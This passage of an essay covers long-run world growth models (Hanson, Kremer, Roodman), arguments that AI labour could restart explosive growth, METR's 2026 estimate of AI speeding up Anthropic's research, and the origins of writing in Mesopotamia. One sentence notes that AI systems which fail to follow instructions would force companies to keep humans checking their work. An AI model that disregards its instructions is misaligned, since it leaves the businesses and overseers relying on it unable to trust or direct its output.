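Hanson predicts the next mode by assuming it will be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of the three past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BCE to 2040.

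Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate", but his other fit does not give a precise one. That fit is a plain sum of four modes, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and it matches the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. The additional mode splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller accelerations, one of about fifteen times and one of just under four. If the next acceleration resembles one of the four in this version, the next doubling time could be about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. A doubling time of four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary but is imaginable.

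Hanson prefers the three-mode version because he can't find a good interpretation for the mode with a 58-year doubling time, which seems to be there only to smooth the transition. That is a fair reason, but his own test favours the four-mode version. He refitted both versions to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the twentieth century. World product grew 37-fold, while the four-mode version forecast 35-fold growth and the three-mode version 22-fold. He gave the wider range, from one month to four years, when he first announced the work in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998.

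The arrival dates are less well supported. If industry had ended after multiplying world product by as much as farming did, it would have ended in 1976. If it had matched hunting, it would have ended in 1996. Hanson reports both dates and explains that industry has already produced more growth than either earlier mode, even though by one definition it has not fully arrived. He then offers later dates. Using the sixteen doublings of brain size as a third precedent gives 2072. Alternatively, he counts a mode's doublings only from the moment it overtakes its predecessor. Industry's count then starts in 2020, and the next mode arrives in 2067 or 2075, or in 2120 if brain size is the precedent.

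The alternative count is reasonable, but the data give no reason to prefer it to the count that failed. Hanson accepts that his estimates of timing are less reliable than his estimates of speed. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he used the supply of investment capital instead to estimate that the fast mode was about a century and a half away.

### No step for cities, writing or states

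In this model, farming overtakes hunting more than a thousand years before the first cities. Farming then grows at a constant rate through the invention of writing, the first states, the Roman empire and the printing press. So if only jumps in growth marked new eras, the rise of civilisation would not have begun one.

The data are too coarse to support that conclusion. The series is based on Kremer's population figures, which have one entry per millennium for the relevant period.

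| Period | World population at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 million | 0.005% |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 5 million | 0.034% |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 million | 0.069% |
| 3000–2000 BCE | 14 million | 0.066% |
| 2000–1000 BCE | 27 million | 0.062% |

Growth rose about fifteenfold from the first row to the third, which covers the first cities and the first writing. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, identifies the same millennium as one of two periods when world output appears to have doubled unusually abruptly compared with earlier growth. This could be read as a step at the birth of civilisation, but the figures cannot show whether the surge came before or after the cities, and growth then stayed level for two thousand years while states and writing spread.

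Figures for world product would also not show a change in kind that left output the same, such as a village coming under a king's rule.

### One accelerating curve

Kremer explains the same history without any steps. He assumes that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it, and that each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Kremer adds Malthus's assumption that technology limits population, because any improvement lets the population grow until income falls back to subsistence. The population's growth rate must then also be proportional to its size.

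Suppose a population of ten million takes a thousand years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population would become infinite after two thousand years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth has been slowing for decades.

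This failure does not refute Kremer's model, because he expected its assumptions to stop holding. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell. Kremer attributes the fall to rising incomes, since richer families have fewer children. Higher output then no longer leads to more inventors, unless machines do the inventing.

Kremer finds that, over 37 periods since one million BCE, population alone accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in its growth rate, or 62 per cent when he gives longer periods more weight. His more original evidence comes from regions that lost contact with one another around 10,000 BCE, when the ice sheets melted and the sea rose. If larger populations invent faster, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia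 and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years before. Kremer calculates that the chance of the five regions falling in this order at random is 1 in 120. This supports his view that larger populations invent faster, but it is one ranking of five places, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

Even Kremer allows that there may have been a step. In a statistical test, he finds no break in 1800 when he uses all the data, but he does find one if he leaves out the years after 1960, when population growth levelled off. He thinks research may well have become more productive around the time of the Industrial Revolution.

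David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, produced the most careful version of the smooth curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models world product with the equation

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world product and s is a constant. (He also includes depreciation and random shocks.) If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simplest model. At any value above 0, the curve eventually reaches infinity. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data since 10,000 BCE. An economy twice as large then grows about 46 per cent faster, and each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

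The random shocks are his main improvement. An epidemic that delays an invention also delays everything that would have followed from it, so the model produces a range of possible histories. When the model starts from the world product of 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047 in the median history, and eventually in almost all of them.

Roodman does not believe in infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the equation leaves out something that would come to matter, such as natural resources. In one simulation he let production use them up, and output soared and then crashed to zero. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look.

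### Where each model fits badly

World product grew faster than Roodman's equation predicts between 1820 and 1913, and it has grown more slowly than predicted since 1960. One would expect a step to produce this pattern of a burst followed by a levelling-off.

The equation also works poorly for prehistory. When Roodman fits it to a million years of data, it implies a 97.8 per cent chance that early humans' economic growth would never take off. When he drops the three oldest data points and starts in 10,000 BCE, that chance falls to less than one in a billion. He mildly prefers the shorter series, partly because the arrival of language may have changed how technology accumulates. The smooth curve therefore works best if it begins after an earlier break.

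Steps don't explain recent decades either. Hanson's preferred fit implies that world product grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but Roodman's figures show that it doubled. Adding De Long's allowance for new goods raises the measured growth to about 2.3-fold, still well short of what the fit implies.

Roodman is relaxed about the slowdown. His plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he says this one may be different.

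Hanson compared the two approaches and reported an average error of 10 per cent for the best hyperbolic curve, against less than 2 per cent for his own. But his curves ought to fit better, because they have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has about three. The hyperbola he tested also lacked Roodman's random shocks, which allow output to depart from the trend.

### What anyone knows about ancient growth

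Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks the data are too poor to decide between the two views. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to "a single speculative paragraph" in an earlier book. He is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost nothing to show that the acceleration continued an older trend.

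Agreement between sources does little to show that their estimates are accurate. De Long remarked that nearly all long-run population estimates are close together, but that this shows only that they agree. Roodman explains that they agree because successive authors copied or adjusted one another's figures. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of plus or minus 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE, 75 per cent for 1 CE and 25 per cent for 1700.

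Errors of that size can turn an apparent acceleration into a slowdown. In the standard figures, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. Growth looks faster in the second period, because the population rose 43-fold over the first ten thousand years and would have risen about 450-fold in the same time at the later pace. But if 255 million people were alive in 1 CE, which is 50 per cent more and well within the margin of error, the population rose 64-fold in the first period, and the later pace would have produced only a 30-fold increase over ten thousand years.

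Estimates of output are even more doubtful. Roodman objects that De Long took a relation from a period when incomes were escaping the limits set by population and applied it to a period when they were not. De Long's method implies that average income rose by more than a fifth between 1 and 1000 CE, whereas Maddison's later estimates show it falling slightly.

Roodman also found an apparent error in one of Hanson's two replacement figures, half a million people at about 750,000 BCE. The figure comes from a 1984 paper, but the land area and population density stated in that paper multiply to nearly 10 million. Hanson's other replacement figure, about ten thousand people two million years ago, is based on genetic evidence about the ancestors of people now living, and the total population at the time may have been much larger. The evidence for the doubling time of 224,000 years is therefore weak.

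Kremer can partly defend his smooth curve, because the historians who compiled his main source seem to have believed that population jumped after major inventions and then levelled off. If that belief guided their guesses, it would have biased the figures against his curve. Roodman raised and then lowered all his historical figures in line with their uncertainty, and the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. But he moved every figure in the same direction each time, and the example of 1 CE shows that a single error in the middle of the series can distort the trend more.

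### Roodman's reply and the argument that followed

In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman objected that it mostly tests the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel asks whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. But the growth rate heads to infinity at any B above 0, so evidence against B = 1 does little to rule out an explosion. Garfinkel accepted the point. His own estimate of B from population data up to 1700 ranges from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes steady growth (B = 0) and values close to Roodman's 0.55.

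Roodman added that people who describe history as a series of steps rarely say what data would prove them wrong, and that any curve fits if error is defined loosely enough. He also sees no theory behind Hanson's version, which, taken literally, implies that every later revolution was present from the start and growing too slowly to notice. The fitted numbers support this objection, since Hanson's industrial mode, traced back to 1700, would have been producing less than a millionth of what one person needs to survive.

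Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that a smooth model should be the default because it needs fewer assumptions. Garfinkel answered that farming and industrial economies differ too much for one equation. Before industrialisation, most energy came from muscle, wind and wood, hardly anyone could read, and organised research played almost no part in growth. Christiano replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump harder to explain, since something has to make them all change together. As an example of such a link, Garfinkel cited the economic historian Robert Allen's account of England, in which trade raised wages, and high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

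Garfinkel, Roodman and Christiano did not settle whether growth has moved in steps. Garfinkel ended by calling the two views at least comparably plausible. Roodman said that growth may well have come in episodes. His favourite part of Garfinkel's work was the radiocarbon evidence, which suggests that farming brought a distinct acceleration in several regions. Christiano distrusts that evidence, and Garfinkel himself thinks there is about a one in three chance that it is uninformative.

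The case for a future growth explosion does not depend heavily on the answer. Roodman points out that Hanson's steps, each much faster than the last, would also end in something like a singularity. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky similarly concludes that an explosion this century would remain plausible if the smooth curve turned out to be wrong, though the argument for it would be somewhat weaker.

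### Two transitions and a third

Even if Hanson is right that growth has moved in steps, two accelerations of similar size are weak evidence that a third will resemble them. Farming halved the economy's doubling time 7.9 times, and industry halved it another 7.2 times. If each acceleration, measured in halvings, is a random draw from the same bell curve, the standard 95 per cent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from an hour and a half to seven years, and the upper end is slightly slower than growth in the industrial era.

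If brain growth is counted as an additional case, the same formula narrows the range to between four days and seven weeks. Nearly all the apparent precision therefore comes from treating the size of animal brains as an early form of the economy. The calculation also treats the fitted speeds as exact, though they are far from exact.

The past transitions are better evidence that another acceleration is possible. Growth in the richest countries has been fairly steady for more than a century, but it may not stay that way. Someone who had extrapolated the farming economy's growth in 1700 would have been badly wrong. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes an "ignorance perspective", which holds that because growth has sped up so much before, we should give some probability to its doing so again, even if we don't trust any particular model. Garfinkel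 says that, if the step model were right, a natural estimate would put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 per cent.

That estimate specifies neither a date nor a cause. A jump in the year 4000 would be consistent with it. Farming and industry had little in common as technologies, and on Hanson's own fit they took over in different ways. The growth record so far would look the same whether the next acceleration came from AI, came from something nobody has yet thought of, or never came.

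## How labour made by machines could change growth again

The growth record does not show what would cause another acceleration, but Kremer's model suggests a possible cause without extrapolating from past growth. In the model, higher output supports more people, whose ideas raise output further. This loop breaks when richer families start having fewer children. If AI systems (or copies of human minds) could do people's work, higher output could again increase the number of workers and researchers, and the loop would restart.

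### The loop and how it broke

Tom Davidson worked this argument out in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. It depends on which inputs to production are *accumulable*, meaning that more output leads to more of the input. Machines have always been accumulable, because people can use part of what they produce to build more of them. Labour was accumulable too, as long as food limited population. Davidson dates the end of this to about 1880, when birth rates in developed countries were falling even though incomes were rising.

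| Period | What extra output leads to | Growth of world product |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people, who have more ideas | Speeds up |
| Since about 1880 | Richer people, but not more of them | Roughly steady |
| If AI can replace workers | More AI workers, which produce more ideas | Speeds up again |

The loop can make growth accelerate because any number of people can use the same idea at once, a point the economist Paul Romer stressed in 1990. Copying every factory and hiring a second workforce to run the copies would double output without a new design. If the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

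This would explain why Roodman's smooth curve overestimates growth since 1960. His equation assumes that labour can be accumulated, so it should stop fitting once that is no longer true. Davidson would trust such an equation to predict future growth only if AI can replace human workers.

The loop may have ended for another reason, such as ideas becoming harder to find. Davidson replies that in the growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century despite this if population had still responded to output. But that reply relies on the same family of models that sceptics doubt, and he accepts that the cause is uncertain. He also acknowledges that most research on very long-run growth emphasises a structural change around the Industrial Revolution rather than a loop that had been running all along.

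Without AI workers, the same theory predicts slower growth. For the last 80 years, income per person has grown only steadily, even though the number of researchers has grown fast. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly, and so should income per person. Davidson considers stagnation as plausible as explosive growth.

### Doubling the machines and doubling the workers

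A production function is an equation that gives output from the inputs used to make it. A common one is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labour. The 0.4 is the capital share, the part of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive the other 0.6.

Doubling the machines alone multiplies output by 2^0.4, which is 1.32. Four times as many machines give 1.74 times the output, and a thousand times as many give only about 16 times. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. Handing out more makes people more productive at first, but eventually nobody is left to use the extra ones.

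Suppose that AI systems can do any job, so that L is human labour plus AI labour. Once AI does nearly all the work, doubling both the machines and the AI labour multiplies output by 2^0.4 × 2^0.6, which is 2. The effect is much smaller at the start. If AI labour is 1 per cent of human labour, doubling it raises L by only about 1 per cent.

If doubling inputs exactly doubles output, the economy can keep growing at a steady and possibly very high rate. For growth to accelerate, output has to more than double, which new ideas can make possible by raising productivity. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how quickly new ideas are getting harder to find. That estimate implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent.

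- If AI can do all the work, doubling machines, workers and research multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Each round of investment then pays for a proportionally larger one, and growth accelerates.
- If output can buy only machines and research, the same doubling gives 1.32 × 1.25, or 1.65. Output fails to keep up with the inputs, and the feedback fades.

On these figures, growth accelerates once the exponents of the inputs that can be bought with output add up to more than 0.68. Capital accounts for 0.4, so AI would need to take over a little under half of labour's 0.6. But this equation assumes that producers can largely make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another, and most objections to explosive growth are objections to that assumption.

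### What an AI worker would cost

If AI workers were cheap enough, they could speed up growth even if technology stopped improving. Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, calls growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for reinvestment alone to produce explosive growth.

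One model uses a rough estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetical operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing cost about $15,000. At that price, growth in the model would pass 30 per cent a year if people invested at least a fifth of output, as Western countries normally do. The model ignores wear and tear, even though the cost figure assumes that chips last three years. If AI workers and machines wore out at about 30 per cent a year, the same growth would require people to invest around 40 per cent of output, a rate some East Asian countries have reached.

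The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more. If the true figure is ten times higher, which is within the range of expert estimates, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But the cost of computing was halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold error would delay the result by eight or nine years. The calculation also omits the cost of robots.

### The tenth of the work that AI cannot do

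Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take an hour each, and AI speeds up nine of them a thousandfold. Those nine now take 32 seconds in total, but the tenth still takes an hour, so the whole job gets done about 9.9 times as fast. Speeding up the nine tasks a millionfold would add little, because the overall gain can't exceed tenfold while the tenth task still takes an hour.

Economists who expect bottlenecks think the whole economy is like this. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2017 that automating research could in principle send growth to infinity, but that whatever is essential and hard to improve would hold it back. *Bridging Distant Ideas* and *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, both from 2026, describe later work along the same lines. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Jones and Tonetti find that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every "weak link"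 in production. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* also reports a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept the logic but think the ten-task example is too strict. It assumes every job needs its tasks in fixed proportions, whereas producers can often use more of what is cheap and less of what is scarce. A hospital short of nurses can buy more monitors. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when proportions are fixed and rises as substitution gets easier. The table gives the factor by which output grows once AI makes every other task almost free.

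| Share of tasks AI cannot do | Elasticity 0 (fixed proportions) | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 36,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 128 |

The first column repeats the arithmetic of the ten tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the other two columns. They consider an elasticity of 1/3 pessimistic, because studies of the American economy put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. But those studies measured modest changes in the mix of machines and workers, so they are an unreliable guide to an economy where one input is nearly unlimited.

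The largest numbers in the table are also unreachable in practice because they require unlimited AI labour. Speeding up some tasks a thousandfold cannot raise total output more than a thousandfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computers could have run at most 100 million simulated workers in 2023.

The growth rate also depends on how long the gain takes. Leaving other sources of growth aside, a tenfold gain in output means growth of 29 per cent a year if it takes nine years, 8 per cent if it takes thirty, and 2.9 per cent if it takes eighty. Bottlenecks can therefore prevent explosive growth while still allowing a very large increase in output.

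The gains would probably arrive unevenly. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and AI takes over another 1 per cent of all tasks each year, output rises by 1 per cent in the first year and 11 per cent in the ninety-first, and it doubles in the ninety-ninth. Erdil and Besiroglu make the general point that, where there are bottlenecks, automating the last tasks adds far more than automating the first. Slow growth during the early years of automation is therefore poor evidence about how the process will end.

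The economist Daron Acemoglu's well-known low estimate concerns those early years. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, he calculated that AI would raise total-factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over a decade, and by less than 0.53 per cent once he allowed for tasks that are hard to learn. He assumed that AI could profitably do a limited share of tasks, while the argument for explosive growth assumes that it can do almost all of them, so both could be right.

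### Which tasks would hold out

Physical work is one possible bottleneck. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of doing slightly more of it. If computing power is limited, people may keep doing physical tasks because automating them takes a lot of it. If computing power is unlimited, people keep some of the work only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any amount of computing. The paper assumes that such tasks exist, but nobody has shown that they do. Human bodies can do the physical tasks, which suggests that machines eventually could too.

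*Some Simple Economics of AGI* instead treats human verification as the final weak link. Even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, people may still have to check that the results are what they wanted. By the arithmetic of the ten tasks, that would cap the gain at a hundredfold, which is very large but rules out infinite growth.

Badly behaved AI could slow growth, partly because people would have to check its work. If companies cannot rely on AI systems to follow instructions, they will keep people in charge of important decisions. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they concede that it makes an unautomated share of 25 per cent more plausible.

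Experiments on the physical world also take time. Cells can only grow so fast, and doctors have to wait to see whether a drug harms anyone. More researchers can run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten one that has to last five years.

Energy and land set firmer limits, though distant ones. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and that towns and cities cover about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. If output needed land in the same proportion as now, the world would have room for about sixteen years of 30 per cent growth. Such a limit would allow explosive growth, but only briefly. The calculation also does not cover how quickly anyone could build the power stations. Even China, in its fastest period, grew by about 10 per cent a year for long stretches and about 15 per cent at its peak.

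Governments might restrict AI by limiting the training of large systems or by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold everywhere for decades, because a country that broke them would gain so much. They compare the problem to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its machines and skilled workers from going abroad, and failed. The parallel is loose, since Britain was trying to keep a technology from other countries, while rules on AI would mostly restrain a country's own hospitals, courts and firms.

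Demand could also hold growth back. People pay to watch human chess players even though computers play better, and many may want human teachers and therapists. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that this applies to 5 to 10 per cent of present tasks, which on their preferred elasticity still leaves room for output to grow more than a thousandfold. They find it harder to dismiss a related problem, which is that AI labour, unlike population growth, adds output without adding people who want it, so the same people have to find uses for more. They answer that the world could get much richer just by raising everyone to the standard of living the wealthy already enjoy.

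Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and rate each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. But they put the chance of explosive growth this century, if AI comes to do nearly all human work, at only about even. These judgements are compatible because small risks add up. Five independent objections, each with a 13 per cent chance of preventing explosive growth, would together have about a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. The combined chance would be lower if the objections shared a cause, and several of the nine depend on how easily AI labour can replace scarce inputs.

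Economists have generally not expected such a change in growth. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. But the experts were not asked to consider AI that could replace workers.

### AI research as the first test

If the loop restarts, it should restart first in AI research, where AI systems help to build their successors. The most direct evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic is one of the leading AI developers.

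*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an eleven-week METR study of Anthropic, which drew on performance data, computing use, staffing, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. More computing power did not explain the change, and they tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

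Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling would mean that AI was helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning has several steps:

1. AI improves through better software and through more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
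2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so it takes four to nine times as much labour to go two to three times as fast.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's employees told the company that its internal models made them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's result, though people judge their own productivity badly. If she is right, researchers already work ten times as fast, but progress only doubles because experiments still need computers. The finding is good evidence that AI can contribute to the loop, and it also shows how much a scarce input can limit the effect.

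The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. The forecasters now all expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

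Several of their methods extend recent trends and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR's report influenced the forecasts more than any other source. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, much of the reason for the change disappears. The group has also erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

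### Whether institutions set the pace

On the day the AI Futures Project published its update, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They still call AI transformative, in the sense of a general-purpose technology, and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly.

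Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and risks to patients. They ask whether simulated testing or reformed regulators could shorten the trials, whereas some people conclude from the delays that AI will change little. They think the bottlenecks are real but that people can widen them, and that this work will take up much of the time.

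They also doubt that AI can yet run research by itself. They see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved fast, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected them. METR's estimate is about well-defined tasks, so the two findings would conflict only if AI research turned out to be mostly open-ended and sped up anyway.

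The position develops one that Narayanan and Kapoor took in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean small. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life, but income per person in the United States went on growing at about 2 per cent a year. If AI is a similar technology, growth should continue at about that rate. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that none of those technologies turned labour into something that output could buy. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will remain a tool that people must adopt, direct and check, or become a worker that can do those things as well. A forecast about AI researchers in 2027 does not settle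 this, because a laboratory can use a new system within days, whereas a hospital has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable.

### The economic figures so far

Official American figures show healthy growth but no explosion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But a single quarter is noisy, and the rise over the whole year was 2.4 per cent. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the quarter, and that economists expected large productivity gains from AI in the future.

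| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Since 2019, productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s but hardly faster than its average since 1947. AI may have contributed, but these figures do not isolate its effect, and they include years before AI was in wide use.

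The Bureau's figure for labour's share of output bears more directly on the theory. It was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If machines are starting to replace workers, this share should fall and capital's should rise. But labour's share was already declining long before today's AI, and economists have blamed trade, weaker unions and the market power of large firms. A continued fall alongside faster growth would be much better evidence than a single record low.

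### Faster growth and a difference in kind

Faster growth alone would not make AI the start of a new era. China, for example, grew several times as fast as the rich countries for decades, but its people were entering an era that had begun two centuries earlier in Britain.

AI could also take over most of the tasks people do now without speeding up growth. In the example of the ten tasks, a tenfold gain spread over eighty years comes to 2.9 per cent a year, about the pace of recent decades. By the end, machines would do nine-tenths of today's tasks, and almost everyone who still had a job would work on the remaining tenth.

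The source of growth matters more than its rate. The world economy has never been able to produce workers faster than families raise children. If it could build machines that do everything human workers do, that limit would be gone. AI would then pass the test of removing a limit that held throughout the previous era, even if scarce energy or strict laws kept growth at 3 per cent. If a tenth of the work still needed people, output could rise tenfold or more before it was again limited by how many people there were and how quickly they could do the remaining work.

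## Writing and AI as ways of keeping and using knowledge

A workforce of people or machines can use only the knowledge that somebody has kept. For most of history people kept it in memory and passed it on by talking and showing. Writing let them keep it outside memory. Many comparisons between AI and the rise of civilisation are really comparisons between AI and writing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Did Human Civilization Get Off the Ground?* (2024) credits writing with starting civilisation and calls it "the original Large Language Model". (A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next.) But the post dates the start of civilisation to around 10,000 years ago, more than four thousand years before writing began, and in Seshat's data societies usually grew large before they took up writing.

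*AI's Euclid's Elements Moment* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) matches the stages of AI to the stages of writing. The hand-coded expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s correspond to cuneiform, and the design behind today's language models corresponds to the alphabet. This comparison relies on an old idea that the alphabet made people think more abstractly. Psychologists have tested the broader idea that literacy in general has this effect and found little support for it.

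### Barley, beer and clay

By about 6000 BCE, officials in northern Mesopotamia were pressing carved seals into clay. People in the region also counted goods with small clay tokens. According to Robert Englund, a historian of early cuneiform, accountants combined seals and tokens shortly before 3300 BCE. They enclosed a set of tokens in a clay ball and rolled a carved cylinder over the outside to seal it. On some balls they also pressed the tokens into the surface, so that the marks showed what was inside. Marks on a solid tablet recorded the same information with less work.

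Between about 3350 and 3000 BCE, officials at Uruk added hundreds of signs for goods, offices and people. *Seals and signs* (Kelley, Cartolano and Ferrara, 2024) traces a few of them to pictures on older seals, such as a fringed cloth and a jar in a net. Both pictures often appear in scenes of people making or delivering goods.

Scholars call this system proto-cuneiform, because it did not yet record speech. Damerow (2006), in *The Origins of Writing as a Problem of Historical Epistemology*, counts about 6,000 surviving tablets and fragments. Most are accounts, and nearly all the rest are word lists that scribes seem to have written as exercises. The scribes usually arranged entries in boxes and sub-boxes rather than in the order of a spoken sentence, and expected readers to know the business already. A sign combining a man's head with a ration bowl later meant "to eat", but in these texts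 it records only the handing out of rations. According to *Network analysis of a corpus of undeciphered Indus civilization inscriptions* (2010), only about 15 per cent of the inscriptions from 3300 to 2900 BCE concern non-economic matters.

A tablet from about 3000 BCE shows how specialised the system was. On it, a scribe calculated the ingredients for nine cereal products and eight kinds of beer, using five number systems: one for cereal products, one for beer jars and three for grain. The tablet comes from the office of an official called Kushim, who at one point was in charge of about 135,000 litres of barley. Nobody yet had a sign that meant "ten" regardless of what they were counting.

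By about 2600 BCE, some seven centuries after the first tablets, scribes could record speech and write numbers that applied to anything. Schools probably helped, because trainees could try out signs there without having to produce a usable account.

### What a record adds to memory

People tend to remember the past in ways that fit the present. *The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963) describes how the Tiv of Nigeria recited long genealogies in court when they argued over rights and duties, so British officials wrote the genealogies down. Forty years later the officials' successors were still using the lists, and the Tiv told them the lists were wrong. Families had grown, split and moved, and the Tiv had altered the genealogies to match without realising it.

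In Gonja, a state in what is now Ghana, people around 1900 said that the founder had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler of the whole state. Sixty years later, after two of the divisions had disappeared, people said he had five.

The Tiv lists accurately recorded what people had said forty years earlier, which made them a poor guide to what people currently owed each other. A record that outlasts memory can settle an argument about the past, but it can also hold people to arrangements that no longer work.

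Records also help people who share no memories. In the fourth millennium BC, sealed jars travelled long distances, and an official could tell from the seal where a delivery came from without knowing the sender. When two parties who don't trust each other disagree, they can at least refer to the same figures in a written account.

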